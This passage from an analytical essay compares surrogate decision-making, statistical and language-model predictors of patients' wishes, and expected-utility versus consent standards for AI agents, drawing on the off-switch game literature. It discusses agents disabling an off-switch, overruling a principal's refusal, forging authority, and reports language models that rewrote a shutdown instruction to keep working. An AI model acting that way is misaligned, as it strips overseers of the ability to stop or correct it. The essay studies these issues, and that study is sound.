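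These figures depend on hypothetical scenarios because nobody can ask an incapacitated patient what they want now. Real decisions may be harder for the surrogate, who is tired, grieving and trying to follow a doctor's explanation. The patients' answers are also a kind of prediction. A healthy person may be wrong about what they would want in a coma, so a surrogate who disagrees with their answer is not necessarily mistaken. People with dementia may also express new wishes that conflict with their old ones.

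Later studies show that accuracy varies with the question. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 pairs of patients and surrogates in a Michigan emergency department about an imaginary stroke. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice 76.5 per cent of the time overall. They did well on standard treatments but badly on whether the patient would join a research trial. Agreement was lowest for an adaptive trial, which assigns more patients to whichever treatment is doing better as the results come in.

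High agreement can be misleading, however. Almost everyone wanted the standard clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment, so surrogates could predict that choice without knowing the patient. Bryant and colleagues give counts from which one can calculate how often a stranger would have been right by always naming the more popular option.

| Choice | Surrogate right | Most popular answer right |
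|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot-dissolving drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| Clot-dissolving drug or an ordinary research trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| Clot-dissolving drug or an adaptive research trial | 49% | 58% |

The stranger does better every time. The comparison slightly favors the stranger, because it assumes someone already knows which answer is more popular. But it suggests these relatives' personal knowledge added less than most families would expect.

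In *I Wish I Knew* (2025), Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues studied 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over who answered questions about their own and their partner's end-of-life wishes. The share who gave exactly the right answer about their partner ranged from 35 to 81 per cent, depending on the question. They were most accurate about life-prolonging treatment when there was little hope of recovery, but 42 per cent were wrong about whether choosing where to die mattered to their partner. More than 80 per cent believed they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, yet those who felt confident were only somewhat more accurate.

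Results from dementia care are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies in which the median rate of agreement was 71 per cent, with a range of 33 to 100. It also reports mixed evidence on whether discussion helps. Sulmasy's 1994 study of 50 pairs linked earlier conversations with a 29 per cent increase in accuracy, but Moorman's 2009 study of 2,750 pairs found no improvement. In an experiment with 14 pairs, every surrogate who watched a video of someone with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who heard only a description. Some surrogates may therefore know the patient well but understand little about advanced dementia.

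### Predicting from other people's wishes

If a stranger can predict a patient's wishes as well as a relative can, a computer might do better than either. Shalowitz and colleagues proposed a population-based predictor, which estimates what a patient would want from the preferences of similar people. For example, a doctor treating a 70-year-old man with severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia would enter his condition, age, education and background. If 90 per cent of similar men would refuse antibiotics, that is good evidence that he would too.

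They tested a much simpler version that used no personal details. In American surveys, most people said that being permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate would be no better than death. The predictor therefore assumed that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1 per cent chance of regaining those abilities, and would otherwise refuse it. It was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, compared with 78.4 per cent for surrogates in the same cases.

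The test was modest because the researchers could use only scenarios that the survey evidence covered, and many of these were easy ones about coma or the patient's current health. Few scenarios stated the chance of recovery, so the researchers counted gloomy descriptions toward refusal and hopeful ones toward acceptance. Still, the predictor was as accurate as people who had often known the patient for decades, without using age, sex or religion, which can affect what people want.

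A predictor of this kind makes its worst mistakes about unusual people. Given only Mrs Malette's age and sex, it would have predicted that she wanted blood. That prediction would be right for most crash victims, but acting on it would do her the injury that Enoch describes. Adding religion would help with Jehovah's Witnesses, but some patients have deep commitments that no survey category captures. Average accuracy also gives a mistake about a fear of needles the same weight as a mistake about a lifelong faith.

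Some critics object to statistical prediction even when it is accurate, because they think respect for a patient requires decisions based on the patient's own reasons, which do not include a postcode or level of education. A defender can reply that these statistics are the doctor's evidence, not the doctor's reason. If they help a doctor discover that a patient would refuse treatment, the doctor stops because the patient would refuse, not because of the postcode. Howard and colleagues raise a problem that this reply does not solve. Some groups ask for aggressive treatment partly because they do not trust hospitals to look after them, and an accurate predictor would turn the effects of that distrust into a medical recommendation.

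### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose using the patient's own writing instead. They begin with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population-based predictor might indicate that most women like her would refuse it, while a personalised predictor based on her emails and earlier medical choices might indicate that she would want it.

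Developers would start with a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, and train it further on material from one person. This could include emails, social media posts, health records, questionnaires about imaginary illnesses and games that make the person choose between competing goods. Developers could give medical material more influence by training the model on it more times. The resulting predictor would estimate which treatment the patient wanted, how strongly and with how much certainty. It would also estimate how the patient wanted others to make the decision, including how much say the family should have.

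Earp and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet developed or tested such a system. As evidence that it could work, they cited models trained on the writings of particular philosophers, which convincingly imitated the philosophers' style and arguments. But a model that can imitate someone's writing, or an AI assistant that can guess which flight its user prefers, may still fail to predict whether that person would accept a ventilator. A fair test would collect people's treatment choices, hide them from the model, and compare its predictions with those of relatives and a population-based predictor. Since human surrogates do only a little better than chance on hard questions, Earp and colleagues think the model would not need to be very accurate to be useful.

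Even an accurate model could be out of date. A predictor trained on what AE wrote as a committed Jehovah's Witness would have predicted with high confidence that she would refuse blood. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude material that no longer reflects them, but AE might not have thought to do so, just as she never revoked her form. Her father knew about the engagement and the missed meetings. A relative can provide such recent news even when a model is better at estimating general preferences.

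### Who decides whether to use the prediction

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Twenty-one supported using a predictor if it improved accuracy. One compared it to a road map, and another was reassured that it drew on other people's experience. But 24 said the surrogate should decide whether and how to use it. They thought that since they bore the responsibility, they should have the authority. Some also feared that hospitals might use predictions to deny patients expensive care.

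The other five did not support the predictor. According to the study's abstract, all five based their decisions on the patient's best interests, but the detailed results describe only two of them that way. One of the others worried about bias against minorities. The researchers found the participants through clinicians at four urban hospitals, so the numbers are weak evidence about surrogates in general. The interviews are more useful as a record of what experienced surrogates care about.

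Families' wish for control may conflict with what patients want. Howard and colleagues cite earlier research in which most patients preferred an accurate method to one that spared their family stress. Yet most patients also want their loved ones to make the decisions. Hospitals could give families the prediction as a starting point and follow it unless the surrogate objected. A surrogate with information the predictor lacked could then correct it, although an overconfident surrogate could also overrule a correct prediction.

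Patients can settle much of this in advance by saying who should decide and how. Suppose a man writes, "Let my wife decide, even if a computer would guess better." His wife has his actual consent to decide for him. If she chooses a treatment he would have refused, it may violate his deep commitments, but he exercised sovereignty in choosing her. A hospital that overrode her because the computer was more accurate would take that choice away from him.

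### Whether to make the fewest mistakes

Someone who cares only about matching patients' wishes should use whichever method is right most often. In *Presumed Consent, Autonomy, and Organ Donation* (2004), Michael Gill defended a version of this aim for organ donation and favoured an opt-out system, in which doctors may remove organs after death unless the person has objected. Critics complain such a system will sometimes take organs from people who did not want to donate. Gill replied that an opt-in system also makes mistakes, by burying the organs of people who wanted to donate but never registered. In surveys most Americans said they would want to donate, so he argued that an opt-out system would make fewer mistakes.

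The argument requires the two mistakes to be equally bad, and Gill offers a reason to think so. Respect for autonomy can mean leaving people's bodies alone unless they consent, or it can mean treating people as they wanted. He thinks the duty to leave people alone protects those who can still make decisions. A dead person can no longer decide anything, and someone has to do something with the body. We can still respect only what the person wanted, and we fail equally whether we take organs from someone who objected or bury the organs of someone who wanted to donate them.

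Opponents reply that removing organs against a person's wishes is worse than failing to remove organs the person wanted to donate. You have a right not to have your body cut into without your permission, and many people think this right continues after death, as the right to leave property by will does. You have no similar right to have a hospital accept your organs. If a charity never collects the piano you meant to give it, your wish goes unfulfilled, but the charity has not wronged you as a thief would by taking the piano.

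Gill's argument could still hold if wrongly removing organs were somewhat worse than wrongly failing to remove them. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people who leave no instruction would have wanted to donate. Taking everyone's organs makes 30 mistakes, and taking nobody's makes 70. Counting only harm to the dead person's wishes, taking the organs is better as long as a wrongful removal is less than 70/30, or about 2.3, times as bad as a wrongful failure to remove. An expected-utility maximiser would therefore consider how bad each mistake is as well as how common. Opponents who believe in a right against removal would reject the calculation, because they think no number of fulfilled wishes can justify violating someone else's right.

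The reply is strongest against a government that presumes consent without telling anyone. If everybody knows that silence permits donation and can easily object, silence may meet Bolinger's two conditions and count as actual consent. Silence also becomes better evidence of what a person wanted, since many of the people who object will have said so.

For living patients, too, the kinds of mistake a predictor makes matter as well as their number. Most patients would want to know which kind their hospital's predictor tended to make. Two predictors could each be right 78 per cent of the time, but one might err mostly by keeping people alive in comas when they would have refused treatment, and the other by letting people die who wanted it.

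## Does expected utility already give reason enough to ask and obey?

An agent that maximises Mara's expected utility wants whatever she wants but is unsure what that is, so it has an obvious reason to let her decide when it can reach her. A defender of the expected-utility standard can object that if an uncertain agent will ask and obey anyway, a separate requirement of consent makes a difference only when nobody can ask her, and then it merely stops the agent from helping.

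Computer scientists have studied how far this reply goes, because they want to know when an AI system would let people switch it off.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot whose only aim is to benefit the human. The robot is considering an act that is worth U to the human, compared with doing nothing. She knows U, but the robot knows only how probable its different values are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the act and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once represents any way of bypassing her, including disabling the switch.

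Suppose that she judges correctly and that waiting costs nothing. She allows the act if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so she ends up with U or 0, whichever is larger. Waiting therefore has an expected utility of

E[max(U, 0)]

Acting at once is worth E[U], switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0, so the robot can never do better than wait. If the robot thinks the act might be good and might be bad, waiting is strictly better than either alternative.

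Mara's agent gains as much by waiting as it did by asking in the earlier calculation, 3 in case A and 4 in case B. Hadfield-Menell's team compares the result to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

Even a robot that is 99 per cent confident that the act is good loses nothing by waiting and may avoid a mistake. But this holds only if the robot believes that the human's choice depends on U. If Mara's agent thought she would answer by tossing a coin, letting her decide in case A would be worth only half of 5, and the agent would sell without asking.

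Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot might have reason to wait even if it knew the human's utility function exactly, because the human might know facts that the robot didn't. For example, Mara may have heard that tonight's buyer never pays his bills.

### When Mara may give the wrong answer

Suppose the agent can reach Mara in case A, but she is half asleep on a bad line and gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not she wants to sell. If the agent does whatever she says, the expected utility is

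0.8(1 − e) × 10 − 0.2e × 15 = 8 − 11e

Selling without asking is worth 5, so obeying her is better only while e is below 3/11, or about 0.27.

This calculation assumes that her answer takes effect, as it does in the off-switch game. An agent free to ignore her answer would lose nothing by calling, but above 3/11 it would sell regardless of what she said, so the call would be pointless.

| Chance of a wrong answer | Expected utility of obeying her | Chance she wants to sell, after she says no | What a maximiser does after a no |
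|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | Keep |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.31 | Keep |
| 0.2 | 5.8 | 0.50 | Keep |
| 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.63 | Sell |

At e = 0.3, Mara says no with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. The first term, 0.24, is the probability that she wants to sell but answers wrongly. After she says no, the probability that she wants to sell is thus 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, which is still above the threshold of 0.6. The expected-utility standard therefore requires the agent to sell her painting even though she has just said no.

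For a consent theorist, her refusal settles the matter. The 0.63 is the chance that she has misjudged or misstated her own wishes, but there is no doubt that she has refused. The agent may tell her that she might be making a mistake, but even a mistaken refusal does not give the agent permission. In Groll's terms, her "no" was a demand, and the maximiser has treated it as weak testimony.

A maximiser would often avoid this result by checking again. If Mara says no a second time, and her two answers are independent and equally likely to be wrong, the chance that she wants to sell falls to about 0.42 and the agent should keep the painting. But her answers may not be independent. If she refuses because she wrongly believes that a museum will exhibit the picture, she will refuse for the same reason every time, so the agent would learn more by correcting her mistake than by repeating the question.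 If she doesn't believe the correction, or the call drops before the agent can make it, the two standards still conflict.

The calculation can also favour overruling a yes. In case B, where the agent starts at 0.4, obeying Mara is worth 4 − 13e, so once e passes 4/13, or about 0.31, the agent should stop relying on her answer and keep the painting even if she says "sell". Overruling a yes may be disobedient, but Mara still has her painting and can sell it to someone else, whereas overruling a no disposes of her property against her word. Under the expected-utility standard, this difference counts only through the sizes of the gain and the loss.

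### Mistakes, noise and mixed feelings

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not claim that a robot should always defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car has fairly little uncertainty about what it ought to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

To study less extreme cases, they assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, and that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is then

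Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π(U) is the chance that the human allows an act worth U, π′(U) is how quickly this chance rises with U, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overrode it at random. The first is what it gains because her choices tend to follow U. The robot should wait when the first term is larger, which is more likely when it is very uncertain and she is fairly reliable.

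Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both assumptions and allow any belief and any pattern of mistakes. They show that five numbers decide the matter: the probability that the act is good, its average gain if good, its average loss if bad, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each case. The agent should act without asking if the gains she would wrongly block outweigh the losses she would rightly prevent:

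P(good) × P(she refuses | good) × gain > P(bad) × P(she refuses | bad) × loss

Their corollary contains a misprint, but this condition follows from their proof. For Mara in case A, it becomes 8r > 3(1 − s), where r is her chance of refusing a sale she wants and s is her chance of approving one she doesn't. If r and s are equal, the limit is again 3/11. If she never approves an unwanted sale, the agent should obey her until she refuses more than 3/8 of the sales she wants. A cautious principal can therefore be wrong quite often before overruling her raises expected utility.

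Wängberg and colleagues represent someone who makes mistakes as a perfectly rational person who, with some probability, wants the opposite of what is good for her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this artificial. It makes no difference when there are only two options, because the wrong one is also the worst. But if Mara had three buyers to choose from, she might pick the second best because she was sleepy, whereas someone who wanted the opposite of what is good for her would pick the worst.

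In Benavoli and colleagues' own model, the person first tells the agent which option she prefers in each of several pairs. The agent estimates her utility function from these choices, then acts, does nothing or defers to her. They prove that if her choices contain no random errors, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If her choices contain errors but the agent is certain of her utility function, deferring is never optimal. If she makes errors and the agent is also uncertain, it has to compare the expected utilities of its three options. These proofs assume that she reports her preferences honestly and that both sides know the probabilities the agent started with. They concede that the second assumption is unlikely to hold in practice.

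Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people, each of whom supplied 30 error-prone choices. Agents that estimated their own uncertainty sometimes deferred, but an agent that used only a single best estimate never did. The researchers conclude that designers should not build assistants on models that give only a best estimate. This conclusion depends on the assistant choosing by expected utility. An assistant required to get permission would have to ask even if it had a single confident estimate.

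Adding a small penalty for communication changes one result. An agent with no uncertainty now never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes, because it gains nothing from the answer to offset the penalty. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value being able to stop an AI system not to penalize the system heavily for consulting them.

Some principals give inconsistent answers without making any mistake. Suppose selling a painting would help Mara's finances, but she is attached to it and has no settled way to weigh the two. If the sale scores +20 for money and −20 for attachment, weights of 0.6 on money and 0.4 on attachment make it worth 12 − 8 = +4 to her, and reversing the weights makes it worth −4. If pressed for an answer on two different days, she might say yes and then no. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that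 a rational person who varies the weights in this way will look error-prone to an agent that assumes she has a single utility function. If the agent is also certain about that function, it will never defer to her.

Benavoli and colleagues' solution is to let people say that two options are incomparable, which makes their preferences incomplete. They then prove that, with a rational principal, neither acting nor doing nothing dominates deferring, meaning that neither is better in every respect she cares about. This is weaker than the original result, in which deferring had the highest expected utility for an agent with one utility function to maximise. With several utility functions, acting may be undominated too, and dominance alone gives the agent no reason to prefer asking. A consent theorist could argue that the agent should ask because someone has to choose between two things Mara values,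 and the painting is hers.

### Deference fades as the agent learns

The reply to the consent standard depends on the agent's uncertainty, and a good agent becomes less uncertain over time. Suppose the agent's belief about the value of some act follows a normal distribution with mean 5. If the standard deviation is 10, letting the principal decide has an expected utility about 2 higher than acting at once. The difference falls to about 0.4 if the standard deviation is 5, and to about 0.02 if it is 2.5. If a telephone call to the principal lowers the principal's utility by 1, the agent should call only when the standard deviation is 10.

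If Mara can make mistakes, a knowledgeable agent may also disobey her. Suppose she gives the wrong answer only 5 per cent of the time. In the painting example, a maximiser would still overrule her refusal if it was more than about 97 per cent sure before she answered that she wanted to sell.

The agent can also become more confident without consulting Mara. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Mara's agent can ask her sister, who is right nine times out of ten. If the sister says that Mara would want to sell, the agent's probability rises from 0.8 to 0.97, and the value of asking Mara falls from 3 to 0.4. A call costs 1, so calling Mara was worthwhile before the agent spoke to the sister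 but no longer is. Since the sister says yes 74 per cent of the time, consulting her first would leave Mara out of about three decisions in four.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference as dependent on which sources of information an agent has. It also reports a finding by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell that when a person is not perfectly rational, an agent that infers her underlying preferences can serve her better than one that obeys her instructions literally.

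A defender of the expected-utility standard can accept all this. A secretary of 20 years asks fewer questions than one who started on Monday, and nobody thinks this disloyal. The defender would say the experienced secretary asks less because there is less to find out. A consent theorist would add that the employer has seen the secretary act alone for years and approved, so the secretary now has wider permission as well as better judgement. Only the defender's explanation would let an agent ask less when it has learned a great deal about someone, for instance by reading her old letters, but she has never allowed it to do more.

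Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot made less confident than its evidence warrants is more willing to wait but less useful, because it can no longer tell which acts are worth proposing. Its expected value to the human is highest when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Added uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more options, so this way of preserving deference works worst for agents with the most decisions to make.

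### A penalty for acting without consent

If uncertainty alone does not reliably protect Mara's right to refuse, one could add a concern for consent to what the agent maximises. The simplest way is to subtract a fixed penalty whenever the agent acts without permission. With a penalty of 20, selling the painting in case A is worth 5 − 20 = −15, so the agent keeps it.

If the stakes are ten times larger, a wanted sale gains 100 and an unwanted one loses 150. Selling is then worth 50 before the penalty and 30 after it, so the agent sells. The penalty therefore protects Mara's authority over a minor picture but not over an important one.

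A fixed penalty has a similar effect when the agent is unsure whether it has permission. At the original stakes, it should sell only if it is over 75 per cent sure of its authority, because 5 must be more than 20 times the chance that the sale is unauthorised. At ten times the stakes, it should sell even if it is certain that it has no authority. Guerrero thinks we need better evidence of consent when more is at stake, but a fixed penalty leads the agent to accept weaker evidence.

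A penalty that grows in proportion to the possible loss can still fail to deter an act whose possible gain is much larger than that loss, and a penalty that always exceeds the possible gain amounts to a prohibition.

A fixed penalty for forgery can also fail when one forgery makes many sales possible. Suppose that by forging one letter giving itself general authority, the agent could make five sales, each with an expected utility of 5. The sales are worth 25 in total, which is more than the penalty of 20 for the forgery. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* makes the same point about a bonus for obeying an instruction to shut down. The bonus has to be larger than anything the system could gain by carrying on, so it must grow with the number of tasks the system has left. The paper describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in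 which language models learned that they would be shut down before finishing a list of tasks, and some rewrote the shutdown instruction and carried on.

An infinite bonus for obedience would outweigh success at any number of tasks, but every obedient act would then have infinite value and the agent could not choose between them. The paper solves this with lexical priority. The agent compares options first by whether they obey the instruction and considers their other merits only to break ties, so no amount of success at the tasks can make up for disobedience.

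When Benavoli and colleagues extend the model to an agent that can defer, they assume that people make mistakes about the tasks but not about whether to shut the system down. They justify this by arguing that a shutdown instruction is simple enough for anyone to understand. The assumption also rules out Mara's mistaken refusal. An agent built this way obeys a refusal because its designers gave the instruction priority, without estimating how likely the refusal is to be wrong.

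### Authorisation as a constraint

In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to AI assistants that offer help before anyone asks for it. At each moment the assistant can stay silent, ask, assist (for example with a suggestion or a draft the user can reject) or act. It weighs benefits to the user against drawbacks such as interruptions, questions, loss of privacy and mistakes. Tang, Cao and colleagues exclude acts without permission from the options, because if lack of permission were just another drawback, a large enough benefit could offset it.

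The assistant keeps two records to separate permission from prediction. The first contains its probabilities about what the user wants, including how willing the user would be to give permission, and the assistant updates these after everything the user does. The second is a ledger of what the user has actually permitted the assistant to do, to what, for what purpose and until when. The ledger changes only when the assistant verifies that the user has granted, changed or withdrawn permission. If Mara remarks that she would probably be happy to sell, her agent raises the probability that she wants to sell but leaves the ledger unchanged.

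An act is available only if the ledger permits it and its chance of causing a severe loss is no more than a set limit, ε. The assistant chooses the available act with the highest expected value. Asking for permission to do something can be available even when doing it is not.

In case A, the ledger contains nothing about selling, so the agent may not sell on the basis of the 0.8. But the 0.8 is a strong reason to call Mara. Since the agent may not sell without her permission, asking her is now worth 8 instead of 3, assuming she answers correctly. Tang's team notes that an answer can be valuable because it changes what the assistant may do as well as what it believes. If Mara refuses, the agent still may not sell, however likely it is that she is mistaken.

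In case B, a ledger entry with no expiry date would permit the sale, but selling has an expected utility of −5, so the agent keeps the painting or asks. Tang and colleagues therefore reach the same verdicts as agency law. But under agency law, the agent's doubts remove its authority in case B, whereas in their framework the agent still has the authority and declines to use it.

Tang and colleagues offer the framework as a way to analyse assistants and do not claim that existing systems work like this. The framework also leaves much to whoever verifies the entries in the ledger. For example, "Buy and sell as you think best" may be a genuine permission from Mara, but even though its wording is certain, it is unclear whether it allows the agent to lend a picture to a museum for a year.

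### How sure is sure enough

A constraint on unauthorised acts therefore needs a rule for acts that are probably authorised. Demanding certainty would stop the agent from doing almost anything. Benavoli and colleagues see the same problem with an absolute rule against killing. Driving always carries a small risk of killing someone, so a robot that gave the rule lexical priority might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and engineers can arrange for the system to stop safely. Permission to sell a named painting at a named price could be almost as clear, but most permissions are vaguer.

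Suppose the agent may act whenever it is at least 95 per cent sure of its authority. That sounds strict for a single act, but agents perform many. If it performs 20 acts, each 95 per cent likely to be authorised and independent of the others, the chance that all of them are authorised is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If an agent performs 20 acts, each with a 95 per cent chance of being authorised, on average one will be unauthorised. To be 95 per cent sure that all 20 were authorised, the agent would have to be about 99.7 per cent sure of each. For 1,000 acts, it would have to be about 99.995 per cent sure of each.

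The acts are often not independent. If all 20 rest on the same reading of one sentence in Mara's letter, there is a 95 per cent chance that they are all authorised and a 5 per cent chance that none is. The expected number of unauthorised acts is still one, but a single question to Mara would settle all 20. An agent that relies repeatedly on a doubtful reading therefore has more reason to check it than one that relies on it once.

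Tang and colleagues limit the risk of severe loss for each act separately, so those risks can build up in the same way, although they do set cumulative limits on lesser burdens such as interruptions. One could also limit the chance of any unauthorised act over a year to, say, 5 per cent. But the agent might then have to refuse in December what it did in January on equally good evidence, because its earlier acts had used up the allowance. The result would also depend on when each year began, which has nothing to do with what Mara permitted.

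Defenders of the expected-utility standard also object, more generally, that a fixed threshold can forbid an act with a large expected benefit. Suppose mould is spreading across one of Mara's pictures, and a conservator can stop it tonight. The agent cannot reach her and is 94 per cent sure that its instructions cover the treatment. Saving the picture is worth 1,000 to her. Even if unauthorised treatment counted as a loss of 2,000, the expected value of treatment would be 1,000 − 0.06 × 2,000 = 880. A threshold of 95 per cent forbids it, and Mara loses the picture because the agent's confidence is one percentage point too low. Any fixed threshold below certainty will produce cases like this, because the possible benefit can be as large as we like while the agent's confidence stays just below the threshold.

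A consent theorist can reply that emergencies are different, as Bolinger allows when someone must take a mug to save a life. But saving a picture matters less than saving a life, so the theorist has to say how large the benefit must be. If the required confidence falls steadily as the benefit rises, the constraint becomes a penalty again, and a large enough profit could also justify selling in case A. The theorist can avoid this by limiting the exception to preventing losses the principal has not chosen to risk, much as the German rules on helping absent owners suit rescues better than bargains. Mara's agent could then call the conservator but still could not accept the offer for the painting. A maximiser will ask why saving her 1,000 should count for more than earning her 1,000. The theorist has to answer that protecting what she owns leaves her free to decide what to do with it, whereas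 selling it makes that decision for her.

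## Past, present or future preferences

Suppose Mara's agent knows everything about her wishes. Three years ago she wanted to sell the painting, but she has since grown fond of it and wants to keep it. In five years, when she moves to a small flat, she will wish she had taken tonight's offer. Even knowing all this, the agent still has to decide which of these wishes to serve.

The expected-utility formula averages over the utility functions Mara might have, on the assumption that only one of them is really hers. Here all three are hers, at different times, and the formula provides no weights for them. Consent theorists similarly have to decide how long her old permission lasts. If Mara can speak, she can withdraw it, as agency law allows. But if she asked the agent not to listen to her later, or if she loses the capacity to decide, consent theorists must say whether her earlier words still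 bind. They have little to draw on, since consent rests on autonomy, and Pettigrew (2021) observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have hardly considered what preference change means for autonomy.

Examples in Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) show why it is difficult to serve a person's preferences at one time and ignore the rest. If Erik pays an extra £50 this month, his pension scheme will send him to a theme park full of frightening rides when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't enjoy it then, so an agent that served only his present tastes might waste his money. Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but she has lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics. An agent that served her longest-held wish would send her to the band.

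A defender of present preferences can reply that Erik presumably cares now about whether he will enjoy himself at ninety. People often care about their later selves, but not always. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine Luke, who values his working life so much that he resents the future self who will want to retire and go fishing. Luke saves less money in order to thwart that future self.

### The nobleman's promise

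*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will automatically give the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later, middle-aged and cynical, he asks her to revoke the document.

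The older man has a strong case. He has thought about the matter, his mind is clear, and he will have to live without the land. He also says he releases his wife from her promise. Parfit notes that most of us think a person of sound mind can release others from any commitment they have made to him. A friend who has promised never to give you cigarettes may still refuse when you beg for one, but only because addiction clouds your judgement, and the nobleman has no addiction.

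His wife might answer that losing such ideals proves he can no longer judge soundly, but anyone could use that argument against any change of mind they disliked. Parfit is more interested in the idea that she made her promise to someone else. On what he calls the Complex View, a person's survival over time consists mainly in connections of memory, character and intention, which vary in strength. We divide English history into medieval and later periods without supposing that one country vanished and another appeared. Similarly, the wife may see her husband as the later self of the young man she married. He then cannot release her from her promise to that young man, just as nobody can release you from a promise you made to a friend, now dead, to help his children.

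This is the best argument for the earlier self, but it also weakens his claim. If the two men are like different people, it is unclear what entitles the younger to give away the older one's estate. Parfit finds it plausible that someone making a promise can bind only his present self. He also says that the Complex View makes the wife's attitude more plausible, but he doesn't claim that the view requires it.

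The argument also requires a deep change in the person. Mara has grown fond of a picture, but her memories, character and plans are otherwise much the same. So if she had made her agent promise three years ago to ignore any change of heart, she could release it from that promise now.

### A contented patient who refused treatment

Someone with advanced dementia may have changed far more than the nobleman, and may be unable to release anyone from a promise. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, had described. She read without keeping her place in the book and painted in an art class, and Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to suppose that years earlier, when she was fully competent, Margo had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening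 illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

Dworkin thinks doctors should respect the directive. He separates experiential interests, such as enjoying music or a sandwich, from critical interests, which depend on a person's convictions about what makes their life good. Margo's directive expressed a critical interest in not ending her life in a state she considered degrading. She has forgotten this conviction, but Dworkin thinks her life can still go better or worse depending on whether doctors honor it, much as a betrayal you never discover can make your life worse. He also holds that we respect autonomy because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character. Margo can no longer do this, so her present wishes lack the authority that her earlier decision had.

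Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that the doctors should give more weight to Margo as she is now. Margo enjoys her life, and the antibiotics would let her go on enjoying it. Dresser doubts that most people plan their lives around the kind of convictions Dworkin describes, since many take life as it comes. She also points out that people who write such directives may know little about dementia and may imagine more misery than they would feel. Unlike a competent patient, Margo can't correct this mistake by learning more. Dresser also uses Parfit's view of identity against Dworkin. If only weak connections remain between the woman who signed the directive and the woman who has pneumonia, it is hard to see why the first should decide whether the second lives.

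A maximiser who sides with Dworkin has to give great weight to a preference that nobody now feels, while one who sides with Dresser has to explain why a lifelong conviction should lose its weight because an illness erased it. Consent theorists would more naturally uphold the directive, because Margo never withdrew it, and her pleasure in painting is not a decision to live. The young woman AE, by contrast, left the Jehovah's Witnesses while she was still competent.

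In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska argues against Dworkin that many people with dementia still value particular things, even though they cannot think about their lives as a whole. They may feel, for instance, that it would be wrong to let a friend down. If Margo still values things in this way, rather than just enjoying them, she has some of the authority that Dworkin reserves for her earlier self.

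Dresser's point about ignorance is the most useful in practice, because a doctor can often check what the person knew when they signed. Someone who ticked a box on a form may not have known what they were refusing, unlike a woman who signed after nursing her own mother through dementia. Following the form could then end a life that the person would have wanted to continue.

### Instructions for the next episode

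Some people with a recurring mental illness know what state they will be in when they reject their own instructions. They can use a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract after the hero who had himself tied to the mast, to ask in advance for treatment they expect to refuse. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder might write that if she stops sleeping and starts giving away her savings, her doctors should admit her to hospital even if she objects. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008.

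Supporters can rely on Parfit's exception for clouded judgement. The woman has been through mania before, so Dresser's objection about ignorance has little force. Her ordinary outlook will also return after the episode, and she will then have to live with the debts and broken friendships. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Tania Gergel and colleagues, 2021) reports a British survey in which 82 per cent of 565 respondents with the condition supported such directives. Most of these supporters said their thinking became distorted when they were ill. The respondents volunteered for the online survey, so the figure may not represent everyone with the disorder.

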